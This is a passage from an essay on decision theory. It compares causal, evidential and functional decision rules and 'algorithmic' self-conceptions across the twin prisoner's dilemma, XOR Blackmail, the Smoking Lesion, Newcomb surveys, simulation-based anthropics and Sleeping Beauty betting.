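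A functional agent might reply that she can't be sure her opponent runs a different program. Let s be the probability that they run the same one. Cooperating is worth $999,000 more than defecting if they do, and $1,000 less if they don't. She should therefore cooperate when s × $999,000 is greater than (1 − s) × $1,000, which means when s is above 0.001. Kollin accepts this reasoning in principle but thinks the probability will be too low, because there are so many ways to approximate a theory and the slightest difference prevents cooperation.

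With these payoffs, "too low" means below one in a thousand. In a milder dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the threshold would be one half. For two strangers, s may well be below one in a thousand, but this is less obvious for two copies of one commercial program. When we use the cousin as a test case, we should therefore say that the programs are different, or Anna may cooperate just to be safe.

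The third step is the most open to dispute. It is hard to see why a difference in how two agents choose a holiday should affect what they do in a prisoner's dilemma. Perhaps both follow the ideal theory exactly in a problem this simple and only approximate it elsewhere. Kollin answers that they would then have to draw the boundary between the two kinds of problem in exactly the same place, but this again assumes that the node covers a whole list of situations. If it covers only the present dilemma, disagreement about other problems is irrelevant. A commenter on the post similarly objected that logical nodes are practical devices for modelling what happens when one decides, and that people with different concerns may draw them differently.

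Kollin also considers agents who try to cooperate indirectly. Each asks what the ideal theory would recommend and treats her opponent's choice as partly an effect of that recommendation. According to Kollin, this also fails, because each agent imagines that she is the ideal reasoner and that her opponent, who is imagining the same thing, will cooperate. Each therefore sees an opportunity to defect.

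Evidential agents might still fail to cooperate. Kollin grants that two of them might approximate their theory too poorly to take the correlation into account. Agents that developed from different starting principles might also be so weakly correlated that q falls below the threshold. But a strict functional agent changes her verdict as soon as the programs differ, while an evidential agent does so only when the correlation becomes too weak.

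### How much resemblance is enough

Others who accept the algorithmic ontology are less strict. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski said that nearly everyone who had thought hard about the subject agreed that one controls the policy of agents who "sufficiently resemble" oneself. Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy asked what that meant and how, for example, a voter could estimate the number of votes besides her own that her decision brings to her candidate.

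Demski's own answer was the evidential one. He would ask how strongly other people's decisions correlate with his, and how that correlation changes if he ignores some of what he knows. Ignoring it usually makes the correlation much stronger. He didn't expect this reasoning to change how many people vote. Someone who gives such considerations a lot of weight reasons like very few other voters, so she should mostly act as if she had one vote.

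Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, also require only approximate similarity. Their functional agent cooperates because her twin runs her algorithm or something close to it. They hold that the output of a decent but imperfect copy should vary with the original's, but admit that nobody has a full theory of when two algorithms are similar enough. Kollin objects that they don't explain why a close approximation would be enough.

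On this looser ontology, Anna cooperates with the cousin. If she also measures resemblance by correlation, her verdict depends on the same number as Ben's. We might then suspect that she has adopted Ben's rule and is describing it in terms of algorithms. Or she might really think that her choice settles, nine times in ten, what the cousin's program does. To find out which, we need a case where her choice correlates with something that doesn't resemble a chooser.

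### XOR Blackmail

Levinstein and Soares describe such a case. A woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor, who has found out whether the rumour is true, writes a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it if and only if exactly one of these is true:

- She has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
- She has termites, and she will not pay on receiving it.

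She receives the letter, which explains all this. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or", meaning one or the other but not both.) We can assume that the predictor makes no mistakes.

An ordinary evidential agent takes into account that the letter has come. If she pays, she must have no termites, and if she refuses, she must have them:

- Pay: −$1,000
- Refuse: −$1,000,000

So she pays. A causal agent has also read the letter, and gives some probability t to having termites. Paying would not remove them, so t is the same for both acts:

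- Pay: −t × $1,000,000 − $1,000
- Refuse: −t × $1,000,000

She refuses, because that leaves her $1,000 better off whatever t is.

A functional agent supposes different outputs of her decision function. Whether the letter comes depends on that output, but the termites do not. If her function yields "pay", the letter comes only when the house is sound. If it yields "refuse", the letter comes only when the house is infested. Let t now be the probability of termites before any letter arrives:

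- Pay: −t × $1,000,000 − (1 − t) × $1,000
- Refuse: −t × $1,000,000

If t is 0.1, a disposition to pay costs $100,900 on average and a disposition to refuse costs $100,000, so she refuses. Being willing to pay would only change the circumstances in which she gets the letter. (Levinstein and Soares's own sum also charges the payer $1,000 when she has termites, although no letter would come in that case. The verdict is the same.)

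Updateless EDT also refuses to pay. Before any letter arrives, being someone who would pay is not evidence about termites, so the agent uses the same probability t for both policies and gets the same sums as above. In the 2021 exchange, Garrabrant named XOR Blackmail as a case that separates ordinary EDT from CDT. He thought it much harder to separate the two rules once both are updateless, because an agent who handled probabilities perfectly would get the same answer from either, though he added that no real agent handles them perfectly.

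Termites do not reason, so they are not among Anna's instances, however loosely she counts them. She will therefore refuse to pay if she follows the causal rule. If she does pay, she has probably been relying on correlation all along.

We can only say "probably" because, for agents who choose for their algorithm but are not updateless, the answer depends on the order in which they reason. If such an agent first uses the letter to revise her probability of termites and then imagines a different output, the probability stays the same and she refuses. If she instead imagines the output first and then asks how likely termites are given that the letter still came, "pay" guarantees a sound house, so she pays. Levinstein and Soares avoid the problem because their calculations include the possibilities in which no letter comes.

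### The verdicts together

The table below gives the verdicts for the exact twin, the cousin (with q at 0.9) and XOR Blackmail. None of the works discussed here sets out the verdicts in this form. Some entries come from those works, and others follow from the definitions of the ontologies and rules. Each causal row covers both updateless and ordinary agents, assuming that an ordinary agent revises her beliefs before she imagines a different output.

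| Ontology and rule | Exact twin | Cousin | XOR Blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical, causal** | Defect | Defect | Refuse |
| **Strict algorithmic, causal** | Cooperate | Defect | Refuse |
| **Loose algorithmic, causal** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Refuse |
| **Physical, evidential** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Pay |
| **Algorithmic, evidential** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Pay |
| **Physical, updateless evidential** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Refuse |
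| **Algorithmic, updateless evidential** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Refuse |

If someone who uses one of these combinations defects against her exact twin, she holds the physical ontology and follows the causal rule. If she cooperates with the exact twin but defects against the cousin, she follows the causal rule with a strict algorithmic ontology. Only from this second pattern in the table can we infer that someone thinks she is an algorithm. It also separates FDT, strictly understood, from updateless EDT, as Carlsmith had asked at the start of the 2021 conversation.

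If she pays the blackmailer, we know that she follows the evidential rule and is not updateless, but we don't know what she thinks she is. If she cooperates with both opponents and refuses to pay, three rows are still possible. She may be an updateless evidentialist with either ontology, or she may follow the causal rule and count anything similar enough as herself. The noisy twin would not distinguish these rows, since she would cooperate with it in all three.

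Adding a case does not always give us more information. In one case from Levinstein and Soares, Death predicts the agent's choice perfectly and has already decided where to meet her. She can go to Aleppo or Damascus, where she gains $1,000 if Death is elsewhere and nothing if he is there. She can also climb Mount Olympus, which is worth −$1 if Death is elsewhere and $500 if he is there, because she would get to speak with the gods. Wherever Death has gone, either city is better than Olympus, so a causal agent with the physical ontology chooses a city, meets Death and gets nothing. Evidential and functional agents climb and get $500. Levinstein and Soares expect more agreement about this case than about Newcomb's problem. But it divides the theories in the same way as the exact twin, so asking Anna and Ben about it would tell us nothing more about them.

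### Why the Smoking Lesion is a poor test

The Smoking Lesion, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms described in 1980, is the older case for separating the evidential rule from the causal one. It looks well suited to this because it has the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem and mainly differs in replacing the predictor with a lesion. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, 99% of people with the lesion develop a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of people without it.

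A causal agent smokes, because smoking does not affect whether she has the lesion. An evidential agent, as the textbooks describe her, asks how much her smoking would raise the probability that she has it. Call the increase d. Smoking lowers her expected payoff by d × 0.98 × $1,000,000 and raises it by $1,000, so she refrains if d is more than about 0.001. A functional agent smokes, because the lesion contains no model of her reasoning. She also takes one box in Newcomb's problem, so the two cases together distinguish her from both other agents.

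Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a predictor and a lesion are relevantly different. Suppose someone offers a causal agent a binding commitment to take only one box, before the predictor makes its prediction, and another to give up smoking. She would accept the first because it makes the million much more likely, but not the second, because it does nothing for her health.

The trouble comes from what the evidential agent knows about herself. Levinstein and Soares mention a version of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed functional agent who knows this takes both boxes. An evidential agent should do the same, because she already knows her eye colour and so her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction.

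The tickle defence, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Ellery Eells, treats a desire like eye colour. The lesion affects the choice only by making people love smoking, and a reflective agent can notice this craving, the "tickle", before she decides. Suppose she has a strong craving, and 80% of people with such a craving have the lesion. She is then 80% confident that she has the lesion, which is bad news, but she will be just as confident whether she smokes or refrains. Smoking is worth an extra $1,000, so she smokes.

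An evidentialist with the algorithmic ontology can also reach this verdict, even if she has no craving to observe. As we saw with Dai's theory, she may say that people who smoke because a decision theory recommends it are not like the smokers in the statistics. So each combination of ontology and rule can lead someone to smoke, and we learn very little from her choice about which combination she holds. We could change the story so that the lesion also makes people adopt EDT. But then the illness would be tied to people's decision theory, and it is not clear what their choice would show about whether that theory is right.

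Someone who refrains from smoking may just have imagined that smoking causes cancer, as it does in reality, so her refraining does not show that she is an evidentialist who can't observe her own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares think that supposing an agent can't observe her desires makes the story confused, and Kollin thinks that an agent for whom the tickle defence fails does not really have a choice.

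The tickle defence also affects the other cases. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an evidentialist who uses it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Demski said in the exchange that EDT and CDT do the same thing in the Smoking Lesion. He expected an evidential agent to learn to take both boxes if she can predict her own choice at least as well as the predictor can, and to take one if the predictor can predict it better. The cousin is therefore a fair test only if q is still 0.9 after Ben has taken into account everything he knows about his own inclinations. Otherwise he may defect, and we would mistake him for Lewis.

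XOR Blackmail avoids this difficulty if the predictor is never wrong. The letter is then true however well the woman knows her own motives, so paying rules out termites as long as she has not made up her mind. If the predictor sometimes made mistakes and judged only by motives she could observe in herself, the tickle defence would apply again and an evidential agent would refuse to pay.

Demski suggested that it takes a problem called Troll Bridge to make the two rules really differ. He thought EDT fails there and versions of FDT often succeed. An agent who reasons by formal proof must decide whether to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses and its proof system is inconsistent. The evidential agent refuses to cross, even though the bridge is in fact safe. Kollin describes Troll Bridge as a logical version of the Smoking Lesion but is unsure what to conclude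 from it. The problem may be useful for comparing formal theories, but it seems less useful for finding out what two people disagree about, because few people have any view about what follows if their own logic is inconsistent.

### What surveys and experiments have recorded

The method requires several answers from the same person, but most existing data consists of one answer each from many people, nearly always to Newcomb's problem.

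Bourget and Chalmers (2013), in *What Do Philosophers Believe?*, reported a November 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers from 99 departments, covering their views on thirty questions. Philosophy undergraduates also answered the survey, and *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* gives their results. Of 217 students, 18.4% chose or leaned towards one box, 16.1% towards two, and 65.4% gave some other answer.

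Bourget and Chalmers repeated the survey in 2020, and 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers they invited (23%) completed it. On Newcomb's problem, 418 people (39.0%) accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 334 (31.2%) towards one. Another 323 gave other answers. The percentages leave out about 700 people who skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough to answer.

None of the forty main questions in 2020 was about a second Newcomb-like problem, so the answers don't show which theory each one-boxer accepts. The question closest to ontology was whether someone survives a teletransporter that rebuilds her from new matter; 35.2% thought she survives and 40.1% thought she dies. But this is a different issue, because someone could think a copy of her would be another person and still think her choice settles what the copy does.

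*A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* collects the polls that Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein could find. According to its summary, professional philosophers tend to favour two boxes, especially if they specialise in decision theory. Other groups mostly favour one box, often narrowly, and the largest samples are the most evenly divided. Two annual surveys of LessWrong readers found very large majorities for one box. These readers may have learned to favour one box from the site, or the site may attract people who already do.

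The commenters on that summary noticed that the polls had asked for decisions, not reasons. One suspected that two-boxers hope to fool the predictor. Another replied that academic two-boxers know they can't, and that many would like to become one-boxers before the prediction. A third said he takes both boxes because the contents are already fixed and nothing in Nozick's story rules out a mistake by the predictor. A poll would record the same answer for two-boxers with any of these reasons.

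The size of the prizes also makes these answers hard to interpret. A person who thinks a one-boxing theory has a one in ten chance of being right may still take one box, because she stands to gain $1 million if that theory is right and to lose only $1,000 if it is wrong. If the larger prize were $2,000, she might take both boxes without having changed her opinion of the theories.

Experimenters have had more control over what people imagine. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews the earlier results and reports two new studies:

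| Study | People counted | Took one box |
|---|---|---|
| Readers of *Scientific American*, 1974 | 652 | 74% |
| MacCrimmon and Larsson, 1979 | 19 | 89.5% |
| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | 40 | 65% |
| New study, first experiment | 99 | 84.8% |
| New study, second experiment | 92 | 33.7% |

The readers of *Scientific American* chose to write in after an article that gave an argument for each side, so they were not a random sample. To make it clearer that the choice could not affect the prediction, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told their participants that a computer program had made the prediction using a database compiled beforehand. Of the 40 participants, 26 still took one box. Shafir and Tversky attributed this to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence something even though they don't believe they can.

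That explanation resembles Anna's more than Ben's, though Shafir and Tversky meant it to diagnose a mistake. But they inferred it from the choices, and Ben would also have taken one box, without even tacitly supposing that he could influence the program.

In the *Implicit Decision Theory* experiments, a game-show host offers $1,000, and a machine has already put $1,000,000 in the participant's bank account if it predicted that she would refuse. Refusing is equivalent to taking one box. In the first experiment, 84 of 99 people refused, compared with 31 of 92 in the second.

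The researchers had made three changes between the experiments. They added a sentence saying that the machine collects its information before the show. They asked people to work out the payoffs for all four combinations of choice and prediction, whereas the first experiment had covered only the two in which the machine is right. And they recruited people through a different website. They think the questions about all four outcomes probably mattered most, because Shafir and Tversky had also said where the prediction came from and had still found a majority for one box. But because the researchers made all three changes at once, they can't tell from these experiments which one was responsible. They also excluded more than 70% of the participants in each experiment, mainly for failing checks of attention or understanding, so the people they counted may not be typical.

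They conclude that most non-philosophers who take one box tacitly assume that the choice affects the money, and that these people switch to two boxes when something makes them notice that it doesn't. If this is right, many one-boxers in the surveys hold neither the algorithmic ontology nor the evidential rule. They follow the causal rule but assume different causal facts, and a clearer description of the problem would settle their disagreement with Lewis.

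The researchers also asked the same participants a question that bears on their reasons. Participants imagined waking up the next morning, unable to remember what they had chosen, and said which choice they would rather learn they had made. A causal theorist can take the $1,000 and still hope to learn that she refused it, since people who refuse are nearly always rich. But 56 of the 61 people who took the money in the second experiment, and 9 of the 15 in the first, preferred to learn that they had taken it. The researchers infer that ordinary two-boxers don't separate a good choice from good news in the way causal theorists do. People may also simply like to hear that they did what they think is right.

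None of these studies reports the same people's answers to the exact-twin, near-twin and XOR Blackmail cases. Apart from the question about the morning after, they også report people's choices but not their reasons. So we can't tell from them how many one-boxers are like Anna and how many are like Ben.

A better study would give each participant all three cases, plus the noisy twin as a fourth, and explain how the match arises in each. After each answer, the researchers could ask what the other prisoner would have done if the participant had chosen differently. Ben should say the other prisoner would have made the same choice, while Anna should say he would have changed his choice too. This question would need a follow-up, because a participant who holds the laws of nature fixed might give Anna's answer without thinking of herself as an algorithm.

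## When different combinations give the same verdict

The three test cases distinguish people by their ontology and rule only if those people agree about everything else that goes into their calculations, and they may not. One prisoner might wonder which of several copies she is, another might care about her copy's money as well as her own, and a third might cooperate because she once resolved to. Any of these differences can lead someone with Lewis's ontology and rule to the same verdict as Anna or Ben.

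### The Duhem-Quine problem

Scientists have the same trouble with failed predictions. By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path they had calculated using Newton's theory of gravity and the known planets. They kept the theory, proposed that there was another planet, and found Neptune in 1846. Mercury strayed too, so some of them proposed another planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever found. This time Newton's theory was at fault. The astronomers could not have told from the two failures alone which assumption to give up in each case.

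The physicist Pierre Duhem made the general point in 1906. A physicist derives a prediction from a theory together with assumptions about her instruments and the objects she is studying. If the prediction fails, she learns that at least one of these is false, but not which. The philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the point to our beliefs as a whole, and philosophers call it the Duhem-Quine thesis.

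We also derive a verdict from several assumptions together, including an ontology, a decision rule, beliefs about how the case works, beliefs about where in the story the agent might be, and an account of what she wants. If the verdict seems wrong, we can infer only that at least one of them is wrong, while a verdict that seems right also supports every other set of assumptions that yields it. In the argument over Suzie's bet, for example, Ahmed blamed the causal rule for her loss and Gallow blamed the counterfactuals.

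### A causal agent who may be a simulation

Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs a detailed simulation of the agent, and fills box B if and only if the simulated agent takes one box. The simulated agent must not be able to tell what she is, or she would be a poor guide to what the real agent will do. Anyone who finds herself in front of the boxes should therefore wonder whether she is the simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, use this case to introduce a much more general question. ("Ex ante" means "in advance", and "anthropics" is the study of what to believe about one's own place among possible observers.)

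Let s be the agent's credence that she is the simulation, and suppose that in either case she wants the real agent to end up as rich as possible.

- If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill box B, which is worth $1,000,000 to the real agent.
- If she is the real agent, taking one box loses her $1,000.

She should take one box when s × $1,000,000 is greater than (1 − s) × $1,000. This holds when s is above 1,000/1,001,000, or about 0.001. If she thinks the two possibilities equally likely, one-boxing is better by $499,500.

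This agent follows the causal rule and holds the physical ontology. She thinks she is one physical thing but doesn't know which one. Cooper and colleagues contrast this with the reasoning behind FDT. She can influence either the real choice or the prediction, but not both, while a functional agent takes herself to influence both at once. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing is better by $999,000 for a functional agent, exactly twice its advantage for the agent with the physical ontology.

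Nozick's story does not say how the predictor works, so a causal agent may suspect that she is a simulation the predictor is running. If she gives this even a one-in-a-hundred chance, she should leave the $1,000 behind. We therefore can't infer that someone who one-boxes rejects any part of Lewis's theory.

### Carlsmith's reply

Several writers, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in 2005, have suggested that a causal agent could get the million in this way. Carlsmith thinks this does not rescue CDT, first because it depends on what the agent wants. Suppose she cares only about herself, and the predictor will switch off the simulation as soon as it has chosen. If she is the simulation, she gets nothing whatever she does. If she is real, she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. With even odds, two-boxing is better by $500 on average.

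Carlsmith argues that saying the simulation ought to care about the real agent criticises the simulation's aims, which decision theorists normally take as given. A selfish agent who follows causal decision theory also can't one-box in order to get the simulation to one-box, because her choice doesn't cause the simulation's.

The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma is a harder case for the defence, since each prisoner wants money only for herself. A causal agent may not know which of the two she is, but defecting brings her $1,000 more either way. Carlsmith adds that giving one twin a blue hat and the other a red one would remove the uncertainty. He thinks they should still cooperate if their choices remain closely enough correlated, and he finds it crazy to defect against a perfect deterministic copy.

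He also doubts that a predictor has to simulate anyone, since she might rely on the agent's genes or on how similar people have behaved. Cooper and colleagues suggest in reply that whether I should think I might be some entity may depend only on how that entity behaves. In that case, I might be the prediction itself, even if the predictor never ran a simulation. But someone who accepts this holds a view much closer to Anna's. They now think they might be anything that behaves exactly as they do, and differ from Anna mainly in thinking that they are only one of those things.

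Carlsmith says that this uncertainty is not what convinces him. He imagines practising Newcomb's problem with Monopoly money, trying every trick he can think of, and finding each time that box B is full when he takes it alone and empty when he takes both. When the real boxes arrive, he expects one-boxing to bring a million and two-boxing a thousand, without having asked himself whether he is a simulation.

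I think the first two objections succeed against the claim that CDT always gives the intuitive verdict, because a selfish causal agent still defects against her exact twin. But they don't help with the problem of diagnosis. Carlsmith can tell us that the possibility of being a simulation isn't his reason for one-boxing, but it may be the reason other people one-box.

### Sleeping Beauty's bets

In the Newcomb case, a belief about who one is led to the same verdict as a different ontology. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) describes a case where such a belief leads to the same verdict as a different decision rule. Researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a drug makes her forget the Monday awakening. When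 she wakes, she can't tell which day it is.

Halfers and thirders disagree about how confident Sleeping Beauty should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed tails. Halfers say one half, because she knew all along that she would wake up and so has learned nothing. Thirders say two thirds, because she can't tell which of three possible awakenings she is having, one after heads and two after tails, and they give each a probability of one third.

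Each time she wakes, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose all her winnings go to a cause she cares about equally on both days. If she buys now and it is a tails week, she also buys on the other day. A causal agent ignores the other purchase because buying now doesn't cause it, while an evidential agent counts it because buying now is strong evidence for it.

For a price of £x, the expected profits are:

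- Thirder who counts only this bet: 2/3 × (1 − x) − 1/3 × x = 2/3 − x
- Halfer who counts the bets of all awakenings: 1/2 × 2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 3x/2

Both are positive when x is below 2/3, so both women buy at 66p and refuse at 67p. The halfer's figure is always one and a half times the thirder's, so they agree at every price. The other two combinations give different limits:

| Highest price she will pay | Counts only this bet | Counts every awakening's bet |
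|---|---|---|
| **Halfer** | 50p | About 67p |
| **Thirder** | About 67p | 80p |

Armstrong concludes that we can't deduce either Sleeping Beauty's theory of probability or her decision theory from what she does. We could infer from her limit of 67p that she follows the causal rule if we already knew she was a thirder, or the evidential rule if we already knew she was a halfer.

Her aims make the diagnosis even harder. Someone who cares about the average profit per awakening, rather than the total, values the coupon at 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x, or 1/2 − x. She would pay up to 50p, like a halfer who counts only her own bet.

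Armstrong responds by doing without the disputed probabilities. On Sunday, before she falls asleep, Beauty can use the ordinary probability of one half for the coin, count both purchases that would follow tails, and see that she wants her later selves to buy at any price below 2/3. If she can bind them to this plan, she can bet without settling whether halfers or thirders are right about how confident she should be, on waking, that the coin landed tails.

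To extend this to agents who are not identical, Armstrong introduces "self-confirming linkings". A linking is a restriction on the possible combinations of two agents' choices, and it is self-confirming if both agents make it true by believing it. Twins who believe that they will choose alike both cooperate, which makes the belief true. The belief that they will choose differently is not self-confirming, because twins who hold it still choose alike. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, and then maximises expected utility on that assumption. Armstrong claims that this brings certain gains, but does not claim that it is the ideal theory. It gives an agent another way to cooperate with her twin, by treating "we will choose alike" as a premise that both do well to accept.

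### How far self-locating beliefs can take a causal agent

If a causal agent can one-box because of what she believes about her position in the problem, could suitable beliefs always lead her to the policy that is best in advance? Cooper and colleagues investigate this question. They define the best policy as the one with the highest expected utility conditional on following it, and they allow policies that randomise, such as cooperating with a probability of 0.9.

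Whether the agent is a halfer or a thirder can affect her choice. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor fills box B at random. On tails, the predictor simulates the agent and fills box B if the simulation takes one box. The prediction is right 75% of the time. A halfer assigns a probability of 1/4 to being the simulation, and a thirder assigns 1/3. Both take one box with the usual prizes, but the difference matters if box A holds $1,000 and a full box B holds only $2,500. Evaluated in advance, one-boxing then has an expected value of $1,875 and two-boxing $1,625.

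- Causal thirder: one-boxing gains 1/3 × $2,500 = $833 and costs 2/3 × $1,000 = $667, so she takes one box.
- Causal halfer: one-boxing gains 1/4 × $2,500 = $625 and costs 3/4 × $1,000 = $750, so she takes both.

This agrees with Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's 1997 result that a causal thirder can always follow the policy that is best in advance when the only other decision-makers who depend on her are exact copies of her.

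Cooper and colleagues extend the result to things that depend on the agent less directly. In their main example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if she alone defects and 0 if she alone cooperates. Theodora decides twice, with a drug to make her forget the first decision, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. She reasons much as Dorothea does but is less decisive. Each time, she cooperates with probability 5/6 if Dorothea is certain to cooperate and 1/6 if Dorothea is certain to defect.

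In one version, Dorothea can model Theodora as running three simulations of her on each occasion and following the majority with a probability of 5/6. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so as a thirder she gives a probability of 6/7 to being a simulation. A causal agent with these beliefs can settle on any of three policies:

| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Her expected payoff in advance |
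|---|---|
| 0 | About 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | About 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | About 2.19 |

The last is the best policy available and the second is the worst. CDT permits any policy as long as an agent who expects to follow it would not gain by departing from it now, and all three meet that condition. If Dorothea expects to defect every time, she expects the other two simulations to defect as well, so cooperating in one simulation can't change the majority. An agent who ranks policies in advance would choose 0.88, while a causal agent might end up following any of the three.

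The simulations are not necessary. Under what Cooper and colleagues call Generalised Generalised Thirding, the more strongly something's behaviour responds to a small change in the agent's policy, the more credence she gives to being that thing. If that response is always smooth (differentiable), a causal agent can follow a policy exactly when no small shift towards any act would raise the policy's expected utility, as calculated in advance. The best policy always meets this condition.

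If the response can jump suddenly, no such theory works in every case. Cooper and colleagues prove this for any beliefs that meet two modest conditions. First, if an exact copy of the agent may exist, she must give some credence to being that copy and think that her act makes the copy's matching act more likely. Second, she must give no credence to being in a situation that cannot arise.

These results show that suitable beliefs often exist, but not that an agent ought to hold them. Her beliefs aren't allowed to depend on the payoffs, so she can't simply tailor them to the verdict she wants. But she may have to think that she might be her twin even when they are wearing different-coloured shoes and she can see her own. She must also want Dorothea to have the money even if she herself turns out to be Theodora. Carlsmith's selfish prisoner in the blue hat accepts neither of these requirements.

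### Keeping a commitment to one's past self

In the examples so far, the agent tries to get what she considers the best result at the moment of choice. Schmied proposed in July 2026 that some puzzling verdicts come instead from prior commitments. A reliable predictor who blackmails only people he expects to pay would leave alone someone who had made herself unable to pay. Schmied suggests making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to doing. This "great commitment" would cover the cases of the blackmailer, the driver in the desert and the transparent boxes.

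The hardest test is a case Schmied adapts from the philosopher William MacAskill. The last person in the universe faces two transparent boxes and must take one. The right-hand box will cover her living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because he expected her to take the right-hand box if she saw a bomb in the left. His predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. FDT recommends the left-hand box, because a person who would take it even with a bomb inside almost never finds one there, and so avoids the cleaning.

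On the commitment account, the agent can agree with CDT that taking the right-hand box would have better effects. She takes the left-hand box because her past self would have accepted a tiny risk of death to avoid hours of cleaning, and she will not betray that self. She doesn't have to think she is an algorithm or that she can affect the prediction. Schmied compares her choice to getting up early because one decided to the night before.

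A causal agent can also reach the same act by reasoning that she may be a simulation. Suppose the predictor works by simulating people who see a bomb. If she expects to take the left-hand box, she should be almost certain that she is the simulation, because the real agent would hardly ever see a bomb. She can then take the left-hand box to spare the real agent the cleaning. But if she expects to take the right-hand box, the real agent will see the bomb too, so she may well be real and should take the right-hand box. Either policy is therefore stable, as in Dorothea's case.

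If the account Schmied proposes is right, someone who finds it obvious that she should leave the visible $1,000, or pay the driver, may be responding to the value of keeping faith with her past self. Her intuition would then be no evidence about her ontology or her decision rule. Schmied limits the proposal to cases where updatelessness makes the difference and treats what depends on a choice as a separate question, so commitment alone doesn't explain why twins should cooperate. Schmied thinks the account ultimately fails because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions.

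A commenter whom Schmied addresses as Wei, evidently Wei Dai, objected to the proposal's concession that we should make our future selves irrational, since there may be a more elegant account of rationality on which we should always do what is rational. Schmied replied that the proposal is mainly a way to start a conversation with people who find FDT absurd, and that one could equally describe commitment as a second part of rationality. Dai still worried that people persuaded this way would end up with a confused idea of what rationality is.

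The reply makes the commitment account less distinctive. If keeping commitments is part of being rational, the account is close to a causal or evidential theory with updatelessness added, and the intuition concerns how to choose. The account remains a separate explanation only if loyalty to one's past self is a different kind of reason, like gratitude or honesty, that can outweigh what is rational.

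### What breaks a tie

We can sometimes separate these explanations by changing the feature one of them depends on. To find out whether someone takes one box because she may be a simulation, we can suppose that the simulation and the real agent are both selfish. If she follows the causal rule, she now takes both boxes, while Anna and Ben still take one.

To separate commitment from updatelessness, we can remove the past self. Suppose the agent came into existence a minute ago, in front of the transparent boxes, and the predictor worked from her blueprint. She has made no commitment and has no earlier self to betray, but an updateless agent would still leave the $1,000. Armstrong considers a similar variant of Sleeping Beauty, in which a machine creates one or two Beauties after the coin toss, so no Sunday Beauty exists to make a plan. To keep the same prices as in the original problem, he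 has to add a principle that a problem's history doesn't affect what the agent should do. Someone moved by loyalty to an earlier self has good reason to reject that principle.

We could do something similar with twins. If a causal agent resolves to cooperate and someone then copies her, her resolution is a cause of both copies' choices, so she had a causal reason to make it. If two factories built the same program independently, neither twin's resolution could have caused both choices. Anna and Ben would cooperate in either case.

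Suppose the researchers make the two Beauties who stop at 67p only one offer in each experiment. After tails, they choose at random whether to make it on Monday or Tuesday. When the thirder receives an offer, she now gives heads and tails equal probability, since only half of the tails awakenings include one. She buys at any price below 50p. The halfer began with 1/2 for heads and 1/4 for each tails awakening, so an offer leaves her with a probability of 1/3 for tails. She has no second purchase to count, so she stops at about 33p. If the coupon costs 40p, the thirder buys it and the halfer doesn't.

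But halfers, as Armstrong notes, calculate their probabilities relative to a "reference class", the set of observers among whom they might find themselves. If a halfer includes only awakenings at which someone makes an offer, there is one such awakening after heads and one after tails, so her probability for tails returns to one half and she buys below 50p like the thirder. The astronomers who looked for Vulcan also adjusted an assumption to keep their theory. A new case separates two combinations that gave the same verdict only if we hold fixed the assumptions that someone could adjust to make them agree again.

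We can instead look for a reason, independent of any verdict, to accept one component. Without mentioning coupons, a halfer can argue that Beauty learns nothing by waking up, and a thirder can reply that over many repetitions only a third of awakenings follow heads. We could find out whether the predictor runs simulations by inspecting her equipment. Anna's claim that she is the reasoning in both rooms likewise needs support that would hold even if there were no money to be made by cooperating.

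## Whether better results are a reason to adopt an ontology

Someone might defend Anna's claim by arguing that if people who think of themselves as algorithms reliably end up richer than people who think of themselves as single bodies, that looks like a good reason to think as they do. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT in roughly this way, though they offer the results as a reason to adopt a decision theory and don't mention an ontology.

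### The argument from results

Yudkowsky and Soares measure a theory by the average utility its followers would get if they faced the same dilemma repeatedly. The table applies this measure to the problems discussed so far, using the same payoffs and error rates and assuming that one house in ten has termites.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Twin Prisoner's Dilemma** | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
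| **Newcomb's problem** | $11,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| **Transparent boxes** | $11,000 | $11,000 | $990,010 |
| **Driver in the desert** | −$990,000 | −$990,000 | −$10,990 |
| **XOR Blackmail** | −$100,000 | −$100,900 | −$100,000 |
| **Smoking Lesion** | $1,000 more than EDT | (baseline) | $1,000 more than EDT |

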